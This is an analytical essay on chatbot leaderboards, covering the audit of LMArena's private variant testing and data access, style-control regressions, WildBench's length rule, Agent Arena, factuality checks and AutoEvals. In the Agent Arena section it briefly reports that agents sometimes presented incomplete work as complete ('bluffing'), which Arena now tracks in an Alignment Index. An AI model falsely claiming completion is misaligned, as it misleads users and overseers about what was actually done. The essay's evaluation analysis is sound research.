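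The Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way and two copies of one model can differ only by chance. But Singh and colleagues argued that a company could publish the luckier score, which matters only while the score rests on few votes. By their formula, margins that wide correspond to roughly 1,000 votes, the minimum the Arena now requires before it lists a model. The best of 27 identical variants with 1,000 votes each would lead by about 22 points, while only 14 points separated first place from third in the November 2026 table.

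The gap between the two different versions is harder to attribute to chance. Their margins also overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. If these are the usual 95% margins, a gap of 38 points would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the highest and lowest they obtained, so the true gap is probably smaller. Each version had done slightly better than the other on different benchmarks, and the experiment did not test whether style or substance caused the gap on the Arena.

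### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt the site sends to that model. At the time of the audit, a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could ask for 20% of that model's battles. More variants bring in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

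Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download under some conditions, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that the study undercounted open models by leaving out Llama and Gemma, and put the share for open models at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models to call "open", because the study counts Llama and Gemma as open-weight, and its two open groups add up to 38.6%.

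The Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of them. This explains some of the imbalance, but those companies still collect more prompts.

A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts already has some of the next month's, because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

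### Training on Arena conversations

To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The training runs were equally long, but samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the data. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

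| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled. It had been losing three in four comparisons with Llama, and now it won about as often as it lost. Singh and colleagues call this a low estimate of what large companies could achieve, because those companies have far more Arena data and would tune the mixture carefully.

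LMArena replied that the experiment shows nothing about the Arena, because Arena-Hard-Auto uses a fixed set of prompts and a model judge, with no human votes. This is correct for the 112% relative gain, because no voter saw these three models. But the objection is slightly awkward, since the Arena's team built Arena-Hard-Auto and promoted it for how closely its ranking follows the crowd's.

The MMLU scores are weaker evidence than Singh and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena and don't generalise. But the copy with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points on MMLU and scored higher than the copy with less. A chatbot can also get much better at tasks such as planning a trip or fixing a spreadsheet without gaining any of the academic knowledge that MMLU tests. Open-ended requests from outside the Arena would be a better test of whether the model had become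 more helpful in general.

The win rate also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from style. A model trained on Arena data could learn which questions people ask, how to answer them well, or what a popular answer looks like. In Soumik's tests, GPT-4o had little preference for markdown or padding but nearly always chose the more complete answer, so the judge may have rewarded completeness more than style. A length-controlled score for the three models would have helped to separate the two.

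### Style in the audit's records

The audit measures how many variants companies tested and how much data they received. It doesn't measure the length, formatting or tone of the variants' answers, or give scores for the 26 Meta variants that lost. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, suggests that selection favours traits such as bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. The evidence from votes makes this a sensible guess, but the audit doesn't test it.

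The replies that Singh and colleagues printed to show how they identified each model reveal a little of the variants' style. When asked who they were, most of Meta's variants answered in a few words, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." A variant called "spider" praised the question as "refreshingly direct", gave its name, promised "No fluff" and then added a long paragraph about its name and training. In another reply, it compared its developers to teachers and mentors and invited the user to ask more.

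These are only a couple of replies from one variant, and they don't show whether voters liked it. But they do show that the variants Meta tested differed in style, whatever else Meta had changed. If Meta had chosen between "spider" and a terse variant by their Arena scores, it would partly have been choosing a style, whether or not anyone there saw it that way.

The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta in its summary, but says that one company tested 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place. The chat-tuned Maverick fits that description. Selection may have added to its score, but Zuckerberg also described deliberate tuning. Outsiders don't have the other variants' scores, so they can't tell whether Maverick beat the next best variant by 2 points or by 50, or how much of its score came from selection rather than tuning.

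### Was the policy secret?

Singh and colleagues call the testing of many variants an undisclosed policy. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules (LMSYS, 2024), as updated that May, do describe private testing. Developers could submit unreleased models under an anonymous label, and the organisers would privately share the rating and up to 20% of the votes, then remove the model. But the rules did not state that a company could test dozens of variants at once and release only its favourite. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording left this unclear.

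LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere with nine pre-release tests since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Hooker complained to TechCrunch that only a handful of companies had been told about the option. The audit found no private models from academic labs. Being allowed to test many variants does little for a developer who doesn't know about the option or has only one model to test.

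### What had changed by late 2026

After the reply, Singh, Nan and colleagues repeated their main claims about private testing, unequal access to data and the risk of overfitting in slides for NeurIPS in late 2025. They also included the live test again.

The Arena adopted some changes. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in mid-2025, openly states that developers may test multiple variants and commits the Arena to publishing a list of retired models. The audit had found that 205 of 243 public models hardly ever appeared in battles any more, while the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In July 2025 the Arena also strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The filter limits how many battles are kept for each of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes and should make memorised prompts less useful.

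In its reply, LMArena said it planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" label it introduced on 18 September 2025 is broader, because it doesn't depend on how many models the developer tested, but the rules give no number for "enough" fresh votes. The label deals well with scores that are high by luck, but it can't correct for selection on style, because fresh voters will probably share the tastes of the earlier ones.

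The Arena rejected the two proposals that would have revealed the most about selection. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every variant's score and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. According to TechCrunch, the Arena said it "makes no sense" to show scores for models that the public can't try. Willison's milder request was for a note beside each leading model saying how many variants its developer had tested and how they scored. Arena's *FAQ* still says only that developers test different numbers of variants and that the released one appears under its official name.

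Developers also still receive conversation data from their private tests, so they can study which answers won as well as which variant did. Since September 2025 they have been able to buy additional samples of user feedback through LMArena's paid evaluations. When LMArena launched this service, it promised that paying would not affect how it evaluates public models.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model follows on the site. A developer could have used the prompt to ask for detailed or cheerful answers without training a new variant. On AlpacaEval, adding one sentence of this kind moved a model's win rate by many points. By October, Arena had removed the sentence letting developers choose the prompt from its published rules, which neither forbid a custom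 system prompt nor require a developer to disclose one.

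## What style controls correct and what they miss

A good style control should cancel any votes or verdicts a model gains when its developer adds a standing instruction to be detailed. Li and colleagues tested this on Arena-Hard-Auto, a model-judged leaderboard with 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They ran three models with no special instruction, then told each one to give as much detail as possible, use as much markdown as possible, avoid markdown, or be chatty. They scored every version with and without style control.

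They control for style by fitting the Arena's regression, with length and the same three markdown features, to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. The scores below are win rates against an early version of GPT-4.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B, plain | Llama, controlled | Gemini 1.5 Flash, plain | Gemini, controlled | GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain | GPT-3.5, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 23.1 | 33.2 |
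| Much detail | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Much markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 18.0 | 30.4 |
| Chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 | 61.5 | 17.1 | 27.3 |

Asking for detail raised Llama's uncontrolled score by 9 points, equivalent to about 63 points on the Arena's scale. With style control, the detailed version scored 1.9 points below the ordinary one. Gemini and GPT-3.5 had smaller uncontrolled gains, and style control put both detailed versions 4.3 points below their ordinary ones. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores by manipulating length or markdown. That holds for the instructions they tried, since no altered version beat its model's ordinary answers under style control.

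Asking models to use as much markdown as possible raised Llama's score by only 0.4 points with the plain judge and slightly lowered the other two models' scores, so there was no unearned advantage to remove. Style control still pushed the markdown versions 5 to 7 points below the ordinary ones. This is probably because the regression learns one weight per feature from ordinary answers, where headings and bold type tend to appear where they help, and then applies the same deduction to a model that used them everywhere without benefit.

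If style control estimated how a model would do with style held equal, all five versions of a model should get about the same score after the adjustment, unless the instruction changed the substance. In the table, style control reduced the gap between the best and worst versions from 16.0 points to 6.8 for Llama, but only from 18.3 to 14.0 for Gemini. Gemini's version without markdown still trailed its ordinary version by 13 points. The answers without markdown were about a fifth shorter, so they may have left out something useful, or they may have been harder to follow in ways that the four features don't measure.

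### When two corrected rankings agree

Li and colleagues also compared the style-controlled version of Arena-Hard-Auto with the Arena's style-controlled ranking for difficult English prompts. They gave each pair of models 1 point if both leaderboards ranked the two in the same order with confidence, −1 if the leaderboards ranked them in opposite orders with confidence, and 0 if either leaderboard couldn't separate them. The average over 20 models was 98.6%. Without style control on Arena-Hard-Auto, the average against the same Arena ranking was 94.4%.

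With style control on both leaderboards, agreement between the crowd and the model judge was 98.6%. This is a very good result for such a cheap test, but it is little evidence that either ranking measures correctness. Li and colleagues also compared the leaderboards without style control and again found 98.6% agreement, although the rank correlation was slightly lower (96.7%, against 98.6% with control). Shared tastes could produce some of the agreement in the uncorrected rankings. Style control adjusts both rankings with the same formula and the same four features, so if that formula deducts too much from thorough models, both rankings will be wrong in the same direction.

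Neither correction removes credit for a mistake that both judges missed. Suppose a model invents a plausible court case in an answer of ordinary length and formatting. If the voter and GPT-4 Turbo both believe it, the model wins on both leaderboards, and style control has no unusual length or formatting to adjust for. Checking the rankings against known right answers would be more informative. Zilinskas and colleagues came close by comparing Compar:IA's rankings with external benchmarks, but their results were too uncertain to show whether the correction had helped.

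Li and colleagues also count it as a success that the correlation between a model's score and its average answer length fell from 0.36 to 0.19. It isn't obvious how low this correlation should be, because strong models may write more on hard prompts that need longer answers. If so, even a perfect measure of substance would correlate with length.

### Credit that length has earned

Arena's explanation of style control starts with an imagined model that is factual and good at code but terse. Such a model clearly deserves help, but it is harder to decide how to treat one whose answers are long because they are complete.

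On the Arena in 2024, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had an advantage of about 43 points. Suppose that voters' taste for sheer length accounts for 17 of those points, and that the other 26 come from useful content that longer answers tend to include. The regression has no measure of completeness, so omitted-variable bias puts both parts into the weight on length:

0.25 = 0.10 (taste for length) + 0.15 (completeness)

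On the Arena's scale, that is 43 = 17 + 26. The table shows the same calculation for three invented models, each compared with the same rival.

| Invented model | Lead in the votes | Lead after style control | Lead deserved on substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough: one standard deviation longer, and more complete | 43 | 0 | 26 |
| Padded: one standard deviation longer, no more complete | 17 | −26 | 0 |
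| Concise: same length as the rival, but more complete | 26 | 26 | 26 |

The thorough model should win about 54% of its battles on substance alone, but style control ranks it level with its rival. The padded model's score is also 26 points too low. The correction therefore scores the thorough and padded models correctly relative to each other, but underrates both relative to models that write shorter answers.

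Style controls change what a developer gains by editing a model's answers. Cutting the padding from the padded model would lower its score in the votes by 17 points and raise its controlled score by 26, which is a good incentive. But the developer of the thorough model could cut useful detail until its answers were neither longer nor more complete than the rival's. That would lower its score in the votes by 43 points and leave its controlled score unchanged.

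The split between 17 and 26 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Longer answers surely deserve some of the credit, since all five judges that Soumik tested nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. The estimated weight on length could also be too small, because models may ramble when they don't know the answer, which would make longer answers worse on average.

### Style that the regression doesn't measure

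Even when style control removes the advantage of bullet points, a developer can still try to win votes by making a chatbot more cheerful. In April 2025, LMArena promised to add its controls for tone and emoji to every category soon. Neither control appears in Arena's changelog, which starts in July 2025, so it is unclear whether they became part of the standard correction.

Which styles raise a score depends on the judge. In Li and colleagues' test, instructing Gemini to be chatty lowered its score by 10 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Style control widened the loss to 14 points, because the chatty answers were also a little longer. A developer tuning a model for the Arena's voters might well have seen its score rise instead.

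Adding more features to the regression would close some of these gaps, but each new feature again risks removing credit that models have earned. Controlling for varied vocabulary, which was associated with winning on Compar:IA, could penalise models for being specific. Controlling for confident wording would have a similar flaw, because such wording is often appropriate when an answer is correct.

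Developers can benefit from stylistic cues without knowing which ones work, because training on votes or releasing the best-scoring variant can favour habits that nobody has thought to measure.

### What a randomised test would add

The regression can't show why long answers win because the models determine which answers are long. In a randomised test, the website would control the style instead. To test markdown, it could pick one answer in each battle and toss a coin to decide whether to strip its formatting before the user sees it. Because the toss is unrelated to correctness, the stripped and unstripped answers would be equally good on average, and any difference between their win rates would be the effect of the formatting.

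This wouldn't take many votes by the Arena's standards. About 38,000 battles would give a 95% margin of error of one percentage point, or 7 Arena points.

Length is harder to randomise because shortening an answer means rewriting it, which may drop a fact or remove a mistake. The site could have a model condense each answer and then check that every claim survived. In the invented example, a successful test would give an effect of 17 points instead of 43, and the Arena could subtract only the 17.

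Even a perfect test would measure only how much a cue sways voters, not whether they were wrong to care about it. If formatting raised an answer's win rate by two points, that might be because people found the answer easier to use. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers, for example, to follow the answer's instructions or answer questions about it.

### A length rule for close calls

*WildBench* (2024), a model-judged leaderboard with 1,024 tasks from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, introduced a much simpler correction. GPT-4 Turbo compares two answers and decides whether one is much better, slightly better, or no better than the other. A clear win earns 1 point and a slight win earns half a point, with equal deductions for losses. A slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters, but a clear win counts in full regardless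 of length.

This method is easy to understand and needs no regression, but it assumes the judge is biased instead of estimating how biased it is. For example, two equally good models might each narrowly win 50 of 100 tasks under a judge that length doesn't influence. Both should score 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. But if the first model always writes 600 characters more and *K* is 500, all its wins become ties while its losses still count, and its score falls to −25.

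The designers tried several values of *K* and recommended 500 because it gave the best match with the Arena's ratings. Across 14 models, the correlation rose only from 0.973 to 0.976, while the rank correlation fell from 0.978 to 0.974. The ratings dated from May 2024, three months before the Arena introduced style control, so they included the crowd's preference for length. Choosing *K* to match them could at best reduce the judge's preference for length to the crowd's level.

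The same comparison shows that such correlations are unstable. On these 14 models, AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate had a rank correlation of 0.924 with the Arena, lower than the 0.960 for its raw win rate. Dubois and colleagues had found the reverse with 38 models.

*WildBench* also presents examples as evidence that its judge isn't biased towards length. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B wrote answers of nearly equal length but ranked 33rd and 5th out of 40, and the model with the fourth-longest answers ranked only 29th. These examples show that length isn't enough to win, but they don't rule out a bias, because a weak model can benefit from long answers and still rank low.

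The rule's best feature may be that readers can change it. Someone who prefers short answers can set a smaller *K* on the leaderboard's page and see a different ranking. The Arena's regression can adjust for average taste, but readers can't set it to match their own.

### Checklists, reasoning and expert prompts

Another approach is to give the judge a checklist. *WildBench* uses five to ten questions for each task, which two models drafted and people reviewed. For a request for a long essay about the G20 summit, the questions include whether the essay exceeds the 1,200 words the user asked for and whether it contains factual data. Length is part of the substance here because the user requested it, and a checklist can take that into account, while a single weight on length can't. Adding the checklists modestly raised the correlation between *WildBench*'s individual scores and the Arena's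 ratings, from 0.905 to 0.925, though those ratings were again based on uncorrected votes.

General rubrics have worked less well. Soumik also tested judges on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Reasoning step by step before choosing raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87%, with smaller and less certain gains for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A rubric with five criteria left Claude at 74% and lowered Llama from 66.5% to 58.5%. Perhaps a weaker judge scoring clarity and depth gives more credit to an answer that only looks clear and deep. None of Soumik's methods reduced the preference for length in every judge.

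He recommends that leaderboards remove differences in formatting before judging, or tell the judge to ignore them, though his study tested neither. Removing the formatting would stop judges from rewarding bold type, but it would also make long derivations harder to read, and it would not remove differences in length or tone.

Leaderboards can also rank models on a subset of prompts. In November 2025 Arena introduced an Expert category, which it describes as the 5.5% of prompts with the most depth and specificity. The older Hard category includes about a third of all prompts. Demanding questions are meant to separate models by ability, but the Expert label applies to the prompts, and the voters may not be experts. Style also seems to win votes on difficult prompts, since GPT-4o-mini fell in the 2024 hard-prompt ranking when style control was applied. With only 5.5% of the battles, the Expert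 category has margins of error about four times as wide as the full leaderboard's, which makes it harder to separate closely matched models.

### The Arena's changes since 2025

Style control was still optional in April 2025. On 26 August, Arena announced that its Search leaderboard would go back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking by default, so style control had evidently become the default for text by then. In October 2026, LLM Reference, a directory of models, labelled the style-controlled text ranking as the default view.

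Arena exempted Search from style control because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. That was sensible, and it raises the question of whether the single set of weights used on the text leaderboard suits poems, legal questions and debugging alike.

If the November 2026 table showed the default view, its narrow gaps already include the style correction. In the invented example, style control removed 26 points too many from a model whose answers were one standard deviation longer than its rival's. At that rate, the error would erase the 7-point lead if the leader's answers were just over a quarter of a standard deviation longer than the runner-up's.

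#### The corrections of May 2026

Arena has since used the same regression method on biases that have little to do with style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and on 12 May it started counting the votes from those battles. Arena found that users in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so it added a term for each bias to the regression.

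Position is the ideal case for this method. The site samples the two models at random, and being on the left can't make an answer more accurate, so correcting for position removes no credit for quality. The company effect is less clear. Users may like an answer that sounds like the previous ones, which would be a taste for style. But a model from the same company may also build on the previous answers better, and then the correction removes some credit for substance.

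#### Agent Arena

Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, dropped pairwise votes. It ranks models that carry out longer jobs with tools, such as writing software or preparing documents. At launch, Arena computed a ranking for each of five signals and averaged the rankings.

| Signal | What it recorded at launch | Room for style |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user clicked approve or disapprove | Yes |
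| Praise and complaint | Which the user expressed more often in messages | Yes |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after a correction | Some |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed after an error | Little |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that didn't exist | Little |

Three of the five depended on users' reactions. Those reactions are probably better evidence of substance than a vote on a chat answer, because someone who asked for a working website can open it and check whether it works. But users may also thank a pleasant agent more for the same work.

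Agent Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so a model can't score well just because it attracted easier jobs or happier users. But random assignment doesn't correct for users' taste. If people praise friendly agents more, the comparison will accurately measure that effect and count it as an improvement. Arena also found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing, and some users will approve of that work.

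Arena has kept revising these measures. The original steerability score covered only what happened after a user's correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Since 30 September the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. On 12 October Arena replaced bash recovery with a count of failed commands, which a language model now identifies. A few days earlier it had introduced an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as deceptive claims of completion. Arena says the first edition compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. An update on 18 November changed the signals and definitions again.

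Arena could use the same design to study style directly. It plans to randomise other parts of the agent, including its system prompt. If Arena told the agent to be brief in half the sessions, it could compare how often users approved of each version's work.

#### Checking facts

Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates the factuality ranking to 14 July. Arena presented it as a more direct answer than style control to the worry that a stylish response can hide errors. For a random sample of battles, Arena extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The response with the higher average probability wins the comparison. A Bradley–Terry model then combines these results with the human votes, giving the factual comparisons a 25% weight.

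The check found that answers on the text leaderboard averaged five checkable claims, and that 87% of all claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual on average. Several leading models lost points as the weight on factuality increased, while OpenAI's models mostly gained or held steady.

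The factuality check measures a part of substance that style control misses, but it favours answers that make fewer claims. An answer with one true claim scores higher than one with nine true claims and one false one, even if the user needed all nine. The human votes, which still have three-quarters of the weight, are supposed to make up for that. The check also doesn't assess advice, code quality or whether the answer addressed the request. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that readers have to choose the ranking from a menu of corrections, so few visitors may see the results.

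#### AutoEvals

Two weeks later, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank a new model before enough people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes. This model scores the new model's answers and existing answers to the same prompts, and each difference in score is turned into a vote. Arena combines these votes with the human votes for other models and can publish a ranking in under an hour. Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

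Arena tested the method with a reward model trained on votes through April 2026. For models released after that, the rank correlation between AutoEval and live scores was above 0.98. When two models were more than 15 points apart, AutoEval always picked the one voters preferred. It also predicted people's choices 8–10% more accurately than general models such as GPT-5 used as judges.

These results show only that the reward model predicts the crowd's votes very well. To do that, it has probably learned much of the crowd's taste in tone and length too. Zhang and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples to make a reward model strongly favor bold type. Arena says that AutoEval scores go through its usual ranking method, so style control may remove some of the effect of length and markdown, but it would leave any bias toward features the regression doesn't measure.

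*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, combines 16,038 human preferences from the Arena with 81,760 answers that can be checked for correctness. Two of the Arena's leaders, Chiang and Angelopoulos, contributed to it. Scoring the AutoEval reward model on both parts would show whether it can recognise a right answer as well as a popular one.

AutoEvals could also make it much easier to select models by style. Arena suggests using them to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full live evaluation. A developer could then compare hundreds of variants without waiting for votes and pick the one the reward model scored highest. Part of that score might come from features that real voters don't favor. Later votes would expose that error, but they would not expose selection for stylistic preferences that the reward model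 had correctly learned from earlier voters.

### The case for leaving style in

Some people would object to correcting for style at all. An explanation that is accurate but hard to follow has partly failed the user who has to read it. When LMSYS introduced style control, it acknowledged that how a model says something matters to people as well as what it says. Arena went further in its post on factuality: "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do."

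The uncorrected ranking may also be the better guide for people who will use a chatbot with its usual habits. A style-controlled score describes a hypothetical version that writes like its rivals, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this version may not exist. Gemini's ordinary answers had a controlled score of 75.5, but when the researchers removed its markdown, it scored 62.5.

That argument works best when users can judge the answers. Anyone can tell whether a recipe is easy to follow, so there is little reason to overrule them. It works much less well for a question about drug interactions, where a reader can't tell that a tidy answer is wrong. It also depends on a model's style being a fixed part of the product. Users can often get shorter or plainer answers by asking for them, but they can't get knowledge the model lacks that way.
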